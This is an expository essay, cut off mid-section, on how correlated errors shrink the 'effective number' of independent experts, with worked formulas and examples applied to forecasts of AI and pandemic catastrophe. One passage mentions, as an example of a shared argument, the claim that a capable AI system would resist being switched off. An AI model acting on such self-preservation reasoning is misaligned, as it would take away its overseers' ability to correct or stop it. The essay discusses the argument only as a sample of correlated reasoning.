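# The effective number of independent experts in judgments of AI and pandemic risk

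## Why a hundred opinions can hold the information of a few

The effective number of independent experts measures how much information a group's opinions hold. It is the number of independent experts, each as accurate as the group's members, whose average would be as precise as the group's average. A panel of a hundred people can have an effective number of five. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described the extreme case in §265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he compared justifying a translation with an imaginary dictionary to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The copies agree because they reproduce the same text, so their agreement is no evidence that the text is true. A second newspaper with its own reporters would provide independent evidence. Two papers that run the same agency report fall somewhere in between, as do most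 groups of experts.

The measure matters most where opinion has to substitute for a record of past events. Two examples are the risks of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, from artificial intelligence and from pandemics. People who want a probability for either risk turn to panels and surveys of experts, many of whom have read the same papers and know one another.

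### Private error and common error

Suppose 100 people estimate the distance by road between two towns, which is 50 kilometres. A person's error is their estimate minus the true distance, so someone who answers 57 has an error of +7. All 100 measure with a ruler on copies of the same map, which has a misprinted scale, so a perfect measurement would give 55. Each person also makes their own mistakes, such as cutting the corners off bends or letting the ruler slip, which push some answers up and others down, typically by about 10 kilometres.

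Each person's error therefore has a private part, from that person's own lapses, and a common part, from the map. Averaging reduces the private part because overshoots cancel undershoots. The private part falls from 10 kilometres for one person to 5 for the average of four people and 1 for the average of a hundred. The common part stays at 5 kilometres no matter how many people's estimates are in the average.

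Statisticians measure this loss using the variance, which for errors that centre on zero is the average of their squares. We can treat the map as one of many from different printers, some with the scale too large and some too small. One person's lapses have a variance of 100 and the map's fault has a variance of 25, for a total of 125. Averaging 100 people who share the map reduces the variance from lapses to 1 but leaves the map's 25, for a total of 26. If everyone had a map from a different printer, the faults of the maps would cancel too, and the average of five people would have a variance of 25. The hundred who share a map are therefore worth slightly less than five who do not, and even 2,000 people sharing it would be worth less than five.

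Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no such tendency to 1 for lockstep. The errors of any two people with the same map have a correlation of 0.2, since they share 25 of the 125 units of variance. Even this weak correlation means that a crowd of any size here holds no more information than five independent opinions. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the general rule behind such limits in 1985.

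The shared error cannot be detected from the 100 answers alone. They scatter around 55 kilometres, and the scatter comes entirely from the private lapses. A pollster who applied the usual margin of error would report 55 kilometres, give or take 1 or 2, and would be wrong by 5. Asking more people would narrow the margin without reducing the error.

Risk estimates are easier to compare and combine as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%, which suits a subject where experts differ by factors of ten. Independent pieces of evidence also add up on this scale. For example, a claim might start with odds of 1 to 1,000, or log-odds of −3 in base ten. A report that is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises the log-odds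 to −2, a probability of about 1%. A second, independent report of equal strength raises them to −1, about 9%. If the second report only copies the first, the probability should stay at about 1%, and a reader who counts both reports overestimates it by a factor of nine.

### Independence given the truth

Competent people should agree fairly often, so independence cannot simply mean that their opinions are uncorrelated. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use a jury as an example. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the next juror is more likely to think so too, because both are responding to what the defendant did. This correlation is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

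The useful condition is independence given the truth, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one person's opinion carries no further information about another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example where this fails. Suppose that sunshine makes jurors more forgiving and that the defendant is innocent. One juror's verdict of "innocent" still makes it more likely that the sun is out, and hence that the others will also say "innocent". For numerical estimates, the correlation that matters is the one between errors, because the error is what remains once the truth is fixed. The opinions themselves can be highly correlated for a good reason. Two skilled weather forecasters give similar figures day after day because their forecasts both track the actual weather.

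Even people who have never met may not judge independently. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, it doesn't remove common causes such as shared witness reports, shared concepts and methods, or an overheated room. These causes matter greatly in large groups because the advantage of size depends on independence. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes nearly infallible as the jury grows. With 101 such jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

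*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces Condorcet's assumption with one closer to real courtrooms, that every juror sees the same evidence. In this model, a majority's accuracy cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the shared evidence points the right way in 85% of cases, neither way in 10% and the wrong way in 5%. A jury of any size is then right at most 90% of the time, because it does no better than a coin toss when the evidence is neutral.

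### Same data, same arguments, same people

Experts' judgments of AI and pandemic risk become dependent on one another because the experts use the same data, read the same arguments in the same texts, and defer to the same people.

Pandemic estimates can share a flaw when they rely on the same data. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) puts the expected losses from future pandemics at about $800 billion a year, based on the frequency and severity of pandemics in a record of epidemics that begins in 1600. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same record to estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. A commenter complained that the data contained too few of the most severe pandemics. If that is a flaw, it affects both estimates, even if the people who made them never communicated.

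Forecasts of AI progress rely in a similar way on METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known chart plots the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the chart first appeared, Todd, in *The most important graph in AI right now*, called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that human-level AI is near. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human task times, if it were as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move every task length by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The rate at which the lengths double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of this kind would therefore bias all forecasts based on the current level in the same direction, but would have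 little effect on those that use only the growth rate.

A whole team can also change its forecasts at once. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected AI systems to outdo the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the team had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was another METR report, on how fast the AI company Anthropic is advancing. If METR's estimate is right, the whole team did well to change its forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that forecasts of this kind overstate what AI can do, and calculates that task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observes in its own work, at a success rate of 80%. Naam may be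 mistaken, but agreement among a dozen forecasts that all start from METR's figures cannot settle the matter.

Dependence is harder to spot when it comes from shared arguments, because each expert may have thought carefully. Fifty researchers might read the same chapter on why a capable AI system would resist being switched off, check the reasoning, and find it convincing. If the argument has a gap that people with their training tend to overlook, all fifty risk estimates will be too high for the same reason. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) distinguishes this from deference using two invented experts, Iris and Jill. If Iris examines Jill's reasons before agreeing, she keeps her intellectual autonomy, but her opinion still becomes statistically dependent on Jill's, as it would if she had taken Jill's word.

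That dependence can sometimes help. Iris and Jill may each know something the other does not, and together rule out an alternative that neither could have excluded alone. Wright also objects to a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more independent experts is always a better guide to truth. Dependent experts agree more often, and the proof assumes that they agree on true claims no more often than independent experts do, so all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If the two groups instead agree equally often on false claims, the result reverses. Wright's objection is sound, and it is a reason to check whether a group's errors are correlated before discounting its opinions for being alike.

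Someone who defers adopts another person's opinion without assessing the reasons for it. A newcomer to a group that works on AI risk, for example, might give the founder's figure when asked for a probability. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement should not move an outsider at all, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who sides with the guru only 80% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Agreement would add something if the follower reached it in a way that could have led to a different belief, such as by running a separate experiment or by looking critically at the guru's reasons, which might have exposed a flaw. By the philosopher Zach Barnett's test, if one could have known for certain in advance that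 twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it alone.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and rejects the assumption behind the formal argument for it. A follower who carefully compared several advisers before choosing one does add information, because the choice is evidence about the adviser, even if not about the question. How much people who work on AI risk defer to others, with or without such care, is an empirical question.

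### Counting heads where no record exists

In most fields, an outsider can do better than count opinions by looking at experts' track records. Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence about an expert, and uses an eclipse to show how a layperson can come to judge one. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to check. Probabilities of catastrophe can't be checked this way. If one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% and another at 0.05%, survival is almost equally likely on both views, so it would do little to show which expert was right, and after extinction no one would be left to check.

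The historical record is of limited help in estimating pandemic risk. Severe pandemics are so rare that a useful record has to cover centuries, and Glennerster and colleagues note that the frequency of pandemics changes over such long periods, for instance with the arrival of antibiotics. People who need a number therefore fall back on asking many experts, and a large survey can look precise even though it may not be.

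The average of 2,000 people's answers is much less precise if those answers hold only five independent pieces of information. Suppose the average, taken on the log-odds scale, is a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a single respondent's estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten in the odds. (Error here is measured against the probability that a faultless reading of the evidence would support, which is itself a disputed notion.) With 2,000 independent pieces of information, the odds would typically be off by about 5%, giving a range of 1.9% to 2.1%. With five, they would typically be off by a factor of 2.8, giving a range of 0.7% to 5.4%, and the true figure could be further out.

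## Clemen and Winkler's result on correlated forecasters, 1985

The hundred people who shared a misprinted map were equivalent to slightly fewer than five independent people, according to a formula whose only inputs are the panel size and the error correlation. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources holds the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on the precision of such a set "tend to be remarkably low".

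*Combining forecasts*, Clemen's 1989 review of the field, traces the problem back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates but judged it unusable because he did not know how their errors were distributed. The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger developed a general method for combining forecasts in 1969. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Winkler presented a model that merges several experts' probability distributions for an unknown quantity into one and allows their errors to be correlated. The merged distribution was quite sensitive to the strength of the correlation. In 1985, Clemen and Winkler used the same kind of model to study how much information dependent opinions can provide, even when they are combined well.

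### Deriving the effective number

Suppose J experts estimate the same quantity. They are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many such questions. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ.

The error of the panel's average is the sum of the J errors divided by J. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of experts. The covariance of two errors is their correlation times their two standard deviations, which here comes to ρσ². There are J variances and J(J−1) ordered pairs, and dividing a sum by J divides its variance by J². Therefore

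variance of the average = [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²[1 + (J−1)ρ] / J

If n experts of the same accuracy had independent errors, ρ would be zero and the variance of their average would be σ²/n. The effective number is the value of n that makes the two variances equal:

σ²/n = σ²[1 + (J−1)ρ] / J, which gives n_eff = J / [1 + (J−1)ρ]

The σ² cancels, so the experts' accuracy does not affect the result as long as they are all equally accurate. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one household or school. They call the term in square brackets the design effect, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

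The variance of the average is the sum of two parts, ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/J. The second part is private error, which shrinks as the panel grows. The first is common error, which *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) calls the "constant price" of correlation. Because the variance never falls below ρσ², however large the panel, n_eff never rises above 1/ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | J = 2 | J = 10 | J = 100 | J = 2,778 | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
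|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.8. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth 10 independent experts, and even a correlation of 0.01 would make them worth only 97.

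### What one more expert is worth

The value of information is how much it improves a decision on average. Clemen and Winkler found that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the truth. With a correlation of 0.2, the second expert raises n_eff by 0.67, the tenth by 0.11 and the hundredth by 0.002.

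Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first experts consulted. With a correlation of 0.1, nine experts reach half the ceiling and 81 reach nine-tenths of it. In a panel of 2,778, the other 2,697 people together add the equivalent of less than one independent expert. This helps to reconcile two views in Clemen's review. Robin Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, and more if they differ a lot, while Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield found that the first two or three brought most of the improvement. With a correlation of 0.5, three forecasters count as 1.5 independent ones out of a possible 2. With a correlation of 0.1, three count as only 2.5 out of 10, and twenty count as 6.9.

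An outsider whose errors are independent of the panel's adds far more information than another member would. Adding one to a panel of a hundred experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 raises the effective number from 4.8 to 5.8, about 500 times the gain from adding another expert like the first hundred. This gain requires giving the outsider's estimate about 17% of the weight. A plain average of all 101 estimates would give it 1% and lose most of the extra information.

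### Unequal experts and negative weights

Real experts differ in accuracy, and some pairs have more in common than others. The general form of the result covers such cases with a covariance matrix, Σ, a square table with one row and one column per expert. Its diagonal holds each expert's error variance, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair. The best weighted average is the one with the smallest error variance, and its precision, meaning 1 divided by that variance, is

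precision = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones, so the expression is the sum of all the entries of the inverse. If all the variances are the same and all the correlations are the same, it reduces to n_eff/σ², the earlier result.

Suppose Ann's errors have a variance of 1, Ben's have a variance of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Their standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1.6) and (1.6, 4), and its determinant is 1 × 4 − 1.6² = 1.44. Its inverse has rows (4, −1.6) and (−1.6, 1), each divided by 1.44. The entries of the inverse add up to 1.8/1.44 = 1.25, which is the precision of the combined estimate, compared with 1 for Ann alone. Each person's weight is the sum of their row in the inverse divided by that total, which gives 4/3 for Ann and −1/3 for Ben.

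Ben's weight is negative because he mostly makes Ann's errors on a larger scale. When she is too high by 1, he is too high by 1.6 on average. Suppose she says 10 and he says 13. The most likely explanation for the gap is that both are too high and Ben is further out. The best estimate of Ann's error is a third of the gap, or 1, so the combined answer is 9, lower than either of theirs. Their plain average, 11.5, would be a poor choice, because averaging their answers gives an error variance of 2.05, about twice that of Ann alone.

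Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the less accurate of two forecasters gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds the better forecaster's standard deviation divided by the worse one's. For Ann and Ben, that threshold is 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 Ben's weight would be zero. Radchenko and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which the second forecast is the first plus random noise. An example would be a newcomer who repeats the founder's risk estimate and sometimes misremembers it.

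Dependence therefore does not always reduce information. If Ann's and Ben's errors were independent, their combined precision would be 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, the same as at a correlation of 0.8. Their combined precision is lower at correlations between 0 and 0.8, and higher above 0.8.

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained Clemen and Winkler's result geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to how widely the data scatter along the line between them. On a chart with Ann's estimate on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, a one-unit rise in the true value should move the point for their two estimates one unit right and one unit up, along the diagonal. Errors scatter the points into an oval cloud. When two experts are equally accurate and positively correlated, the cloud stretches along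 the same diagonal, so a change in the truth looks like a shared error. This is why an extra expert who is correlated with the others brings, as Morrison and Schmittlein put it, "usually very little".

Ben's larger errors tilt the cloud towards his axis. A move along the diagonal is then partly across the cloud's narrow direction, which makes it easier to detect, and the negative weight uses this. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the points expected for two truths one unit apart equals the precision 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1.

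Morrison and Schmittlein also showed that the formula gives "bizarre results" as the covariance matrix approaches singularity, where one expert's error can be calculated exactly from the others'. For Ann and Ben, the precision is 3.1 at a correlation of 0.95, 13 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. If Ben's error were always twice Ann's, subtracting his estimate from twice hers would give the truth. The algebra is correct, but nobody knows two people's errors well enough to rely on it.

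### The formula on real forecasts

In *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986), Clemen and Winkler tried this kind of weighting on forecasts of growth in US gross national product between 1971 and 1982. The forecasts came from four leading econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past economic data. Clemen and Winkler estimated the covariance matrix from each model's recent errors and used it to calculate the best weights. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. By the n_eff formula, four forecasters with correlations in that range are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.2 independent ones.

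The calculated weights did badly. In one case, where the estimates used only five earlier forecasts, the four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. The weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%. A plain average would have given 6.7%. Using twenty earlier forecasts made the weights steadier, but the mean squared error of the plain average was still 17.6% lower on average. In *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, Winkler and Clemen later attributed the poor record of such weights largely to their instability.

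In the 1986 test, Clemen and Winkler also tried weights that assumed the four models' errors were independent. The assumption was plainly false, but these weights did almost exactly as well as the plain average because they were similar for forecasters of similar accuracy. Assuming independence would still have badly understated the margin of error. With a correlation of 0.9, the average of four models has 92.5% of the error variance of a single one, whereas independence would imply 25%.

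Negative weights can help when there is more data and limits on how negative they can be. Radchenko and colleagues tested them on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They set weights below a threshold to zero, but chose the threshold for accuracy instead of fixing it at zero, so mildly negative weights could remain. Compared with equal weights, this improved inflation forecasts by more than 10% and unemployment forecasts by more than 20%. The method needs a series of past outcomes to tune the threshold. For a one-off risk, which has no such series, a plain average is a safer estimate of the centre of a panel's opinions, and the correlation is still needed to judge how far the truth may lie from that average.

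### Testing the assumptions

The n_eff formula assumes that experts are equally accurate, which matters when comparing panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, but their correlation of 0.56 made them equivalent to only 1.4. Combining six leading models with five small ones gave an effective number of 3.8, but the majority vote of these eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number counts experts as accurate as the panel's own members, so a panel with a higher n_eff can still be less accurate.

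For a plain average of equally accurate experts, the formula is exact even when correlations differ between pairs, as long as ρ is their average. The pattern of correlations does affect how much a better weighting could achieve. Suppose 90 experts belong to one school of thought and 10 to another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each school and none between them. The average correlation is 0.41, so a plain average of all 100 is worth 2.4 independent experts. Averaging each school separately and then giving the two results about equal weight is worth 3.8. The plain average does worse because it counts the larger school's shared error nine times as heavily as the smaller one's. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

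A bias that all the experts share is more serious, because the usual measure of correlation misses it. If every member of a panel overestimates every risk by the same factor, that factor drops out of the correlation, which is calculated from deviations around each person's average error, but it remains in the panel's answer. A shared bias of unknown size acts like extra shared error. Let the experts' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and let the unknown bias have a variance of 0.25. The total variance is then 1.25, of which 0.45 is shared, so the correlation rises to 0.36 and the ceiling on the effective number of experts drops from 5 to 2.8. The division of the misprinted map's error between correlation and bias depends on whether one imagines many printers or only one, but the error harms the average equally either way.

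Researchers can check forecasts for bias when they have enough outcomes to compare them with. Clemen and Winkler calculated 32 average errors for their four economic models, and none differed from zero by more than chance could explain. Correcting for these errors made the combined forecasts slightly worse. Estimates of the probability of human extinction cannot be checked this way.

The derivation of n_eff does not assume that errors are normally distributed, because variances add in the same way for any error distribution with finite variance. Normality matters for later steps, such as turning a variance into a 90% range or claiming that no other use of the estimates could beat a weighted average. Clemen and Winkler gave the normal case special attention because it is tractable and, in their view, often a reasonable approximation. The approximation is least safe where experts are usually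 close to the truth but occasionally all wildly wrong together. Such experts can have a modest correlation overall and still fail at the same moment, which is the case that matters most for a catastrophe.

The hardest requirement is knowing ρ. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) pointed out that Winkler's way of combining forecasts is optimal only if the forecasters' variances and covariances are known, and in practice people have to estimate them, usually roughly and from earlier forecasts. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2 over 20 past questions, the standard error is also about 0.2, so the data hardly rule out either independence or a correlation of 0.5.

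Small errors in ρ matter most when ρ is low. For a panel of 2,778 people, a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective number of 20, 0.1 gives 10, and 0.15 gives 6.7. If the estimate is 0.1, an error of 0.05 in either direction therefore changes the effective number by up to a factor of two. The same error matters little at higher values. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the maximum effective number only from 2 to 1.8.

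The effect on the margin of error is milder, because the margin depends on the square root of n_eff. Suppose again that a single respondent's odds are typically off by a factor of ten. With correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, the panel's average would typically be off by factors of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.4. Even a factor of 1.7 is far more than the 5% or so that independence would imply, so a rough guess at ρ is much better than assuming it is zero.

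Without data, someone has to estimate the correlation between experts' errors by judgment. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, ran experiments on how well people estimate correlations. People who stated a correlation directly gave less variable answers than those who used more indirect methods, and people did somewhat better with variables they had experience of. Nobody has yet seen an error about an unprecedented event, so such experience is hard to get. The best available substitute is the correlation between forecasters' errors on questions whose answers are already known.

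## Why forecasters agree: magazine sales, baseball and medicine

Researchers more often report the correlation between experts' estimates, which they can calculate without knowing the right answers. These correlations tend to be high. In a 1980s study by the accounting researchers R. H. Ashton and A. H. Ashton, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages it would sell annually, for years between 1965 and 1978. Each forecaster saw the same five facts: the quarter the data came from, the number of advertising pages in that quarter, how many of those were for liquor, how many were for cars, and how many pages advertisers had already committed to for the year. The average correlation between two forecasters' estimates was 0.60.

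*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists higher correlations from other fields: 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models, and 0.76 to 0.79 for physicians. The economic range is the correlation between the errors of the four models that Clemen and Winkler tested, not between opinions. Confusing the two kinds of correlation can badly distort the effective number of experts.

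### Five quantities that fix the correlation

A cue is a single piece of information on which a judge bases an estimate, such as the number of car advertisements in a quarter. In Broomell and Budescu's model, every judge sees the same N cues, takes a weighted average of them and adds some noise:

estimate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + noise

Each judge has their own weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The noise covers misreadings and slips, the kind of thing that makes someone give a different answer to the same case a few days later. For simplicity, the model gives every cue the same variance and every pair of cues the same correlation, ρ_c. If the judges are also equally noisy and spread their weights equally unevenly, some algebra gives

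opinion correlation = [ρ_c + (1 − ρ_c)A] / {[ρ_c + (1 − ρ_c)B] × (1 + δ)}

A measures how far two judges' weights overlap. It is the sum, over all cues, of the product of their weights. B is the sum of one judge's squared weights, so it is large when the judge relies on one or two cues. The noise ratio δ is the variance of a judge's noise divided by the variance of their weighted average of cues.

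A equals 1/N + (N − 1)ρ_wσ_w², and B equals 1/N + (N − 1)σ_w², where σ_w² is the variance of one judge's weights and ρ_w is the correlation between two judges' weights. The result therefore depends on five quantities, N, ρ_c, σ_w², ρ_w and δ. Opinions agree more when there are more cues, when the cues are more alike, when judges weigh them more similarly and more evenly, and when judges make fewer slips.

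Noise limits the correlation even between people who think identically. If two judges use the same weights, A equals B and the correlation is 1/(1 + δ). Identical weights would produce the 0.60 at *Time* if the noise had two-thirds the variance of the signal. Less noise combined with differing weights could produce the same correlation, so we cannot tell from the 0.60 alone which explanation is right.

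### Weighing the same arguments differently

The weights enter the formula only through A and B, both multiplied by 1 − ρ_c, so the more alike the cues are, the less the weights affect the result. If car pages and total pages rise and fall in the same quarters, it hardly matters which of them a forecaster watches. At ρ_c = 1, every weighting gives the same estimate.

Broomell and Budescu calculated how sensitive the opinion correlation is to small changes in each quantity. The correlation among cues had the larger effect over most of the possible range, and the difference grew with the number of cues. They also simulated four groups of 1,000 experts who weighed eight cues by different rules, with a correlation of 0.5 between cues. The experts agreed on which four cues mattered most but not on their order. Pairs of experts who weighed the cues more similarly did not give much more similar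 estimates.

The same arithmetic applies to people who judge a risk by a handful of arguments. Arguments are correlated if they tend to be strong or weak together. Several arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, for example, depend on AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and all of them weaken if that is wrong. Extinction is a single question with one set of arguments, so the correlation between two people's answers here describes how the answers would have moved together if the arguments had turned out stronger or weaker. The table applies the formula to two people who weigh five arguments without noise.

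| How the two people weigh five arguments | ρ_c = 0 | ρ_c = 0.3 | ρ_c = 0.6 | ρ_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings (5:4:3:2:1 against 1:2:3:4:5) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Half the weight on different favourites, the rest spread evenly | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All the weight on one argument each, a different one | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Two people who rank the arguments in opposite orders can still make highly correlated estimates. If the correlation between the arguments is 0.6, the correlation between their estimates is 0.95. A listener who heard them debate which argument matters most might count them as two sources. Ranking the arguments differently substantially lowers the correlation between their estimates only if each person relies on very few arguments and those arguments have little to do with one another.

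Finding someone who relies on evidence outside the list is therefore more useful than finding someone who reorders it. Broomell and Budescu similarly advise checking whether advisers' cues overlap when choosing them. They also found that adding a judge usually improves a panel more than adding a cue. But in their model a new cue goes to every judge at once, so this result does not cover a newcomer who knows something the others don't.

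The model has no negative weights, so it leaves out disagreement about which way a cue points. But one person assessing AI risk may see fast progress as a danger, while another sees it as a sign that AI will soon help with safety research. Their opinions can then have a low or even negative correlation. A constant factor in the odds also doesn't affect the correlation between log-odds, so if one person's odds are always ten times a colleague's, their log-odds are perfectly correlated despite the disagreement.

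### The baseball test

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues, where people assemble imaginary teams of real players and score points from the players' statistics. They randomly split the experts into four groups and showed each group a different set of statistics. Three groups judged batters and the fourth judged pitchers. Each expert estimated the worth of 40 players from a few statistics, without seeing names. A few days later, the experts judged a second set of 40, including 20 from the first, and Broomell and Budescu used their inconsistency on the repeats to measure noise. Regression on each expert's answers gave the weights.

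| Group | Judges | Cues | Correlation among cues | Predicted opinion correlation | Observed opinion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (batters) | 4 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 (batters) | 5 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 (batters) | 4 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 (pitchers) | 3 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model ranked the groups correctly and predicted each group's average correlation to within 0.08. This test is weaker than it sounds because the weights and noise came from the same judgments whose correlations the model predicted. The result shows that a weighted average describes these people's judgments well, but not that anyone could have foreseen how much they would agree.

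Agreement within groups also did not simply rise with the correlation among cues. Group 2 had less correlated cues than Group 1, yet its members agreed more. The model predicted this correctly because it also included how these judges weighed the statistics and how consistent they were. With three to five judges per group, a few unusual people could easily account for the difference.

### The same opinions, different errors

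Competent judges agree partly because a valuable player looks valuable to all of them. Volcano forecasts are likewise bound to correlate, because every estimate of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will be large and every estimate of the dome's weekly growth in metres will be small. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, therefore measures dependence relative to the true values.

Suppose the true answers vary from question to question with a variance of 9. Each expert's estimate is the truth plus an independent error with a variance of 1, so each estimate has a variance of 10. Any two experts' estimates have only the truth in common, so their covariance is 9 and their correlation is 9/10 = 0.9, even though the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

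Clemen and Winkler's formula for the effective number of experts requires the correlation between their errors. When that correlation is zero, ten experts count as ten, and their average has an error variance of 0.1. Using the opinion correlation of 0.9 instead gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 1.1, which wrongly implies that nine of the ten experts are redundant. This mistake makes more accurate experts count for less: if their error variance fell from 1 to 0.1, the opinion correlation would rise to 0.99 and the formula would give an even lower effective number.

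If errors are unrelated to the truth, one can convert between the two. Let R be the share of an estimate's variance that comes from the truth, which is 0.9 here. Then

opinion correlation = R + (1 − R)ρ, so ρ = (opinion correlation − R) / (1 − R)

When R is 0.9, opinion correlations of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to error correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Ten experts are then equivalent to 10, 1.8 and 1.1 independent experts, respectively. A difference of a few hundredths in the opinion correlation separates a very informative panel from one that is barely better than a single member.

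Broomell and Budescu measured agreement among baseball judges whose estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' actual worth. The judges scored 0.79 on a scale from 0, the lowest correlation possible for judges of that accuracy, to 1, perfect agreement. Judges who are independent given the truth would score 0.5, so 0.79 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between the parts of the estimates that the truth does not explain. Ten judges like these would give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Broomell and Budescu's broader result, that the score in their model was always at least 0.5, means only that the judges' errors never had a negative correlation.

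Cooke's data come from 40 panels of at least ten experts each, 698 experts in all, who answered questions in their fields whose true answers are now known. Each expert gave a range and a middle value. Cooke noted where the true value fell within each expert's stated distribution. For example, a true value at the 90th percentile means the expert guessed too low. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If that roughly approximates the error correlation, a panel of 17, about the average size, is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts, and no panel could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value.

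The error in a risk estimate has to be measured against the probability that the evidence supports, not against the outcome, which also depends on luck. Suppose every patient in an intensive care unit has a 70% chance of survival given everything a doctor could know, and two doctors misjudge this chance independently, typically by 10 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so a doctor's error measured against the outcome has a variance of 0.21 from luck and 0.01 from misjudgment. Both doctors face the same luck, so their measured errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or 0.95, even though their misjudgments are independent. Averaging more doctors' estimates removes the misjudgment but not the luck.

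### Hogarth's formula and the weaker expert

In 1978, the psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula that does take opinion correlations. It predicts the validity of a panel's average, meaning the correlation between that average and the truth across many questions. If v is the average validity of the individual experts and r the average correlation between their opinions, then

validity of the average = √J × v / √[1 + (J − 1)r]

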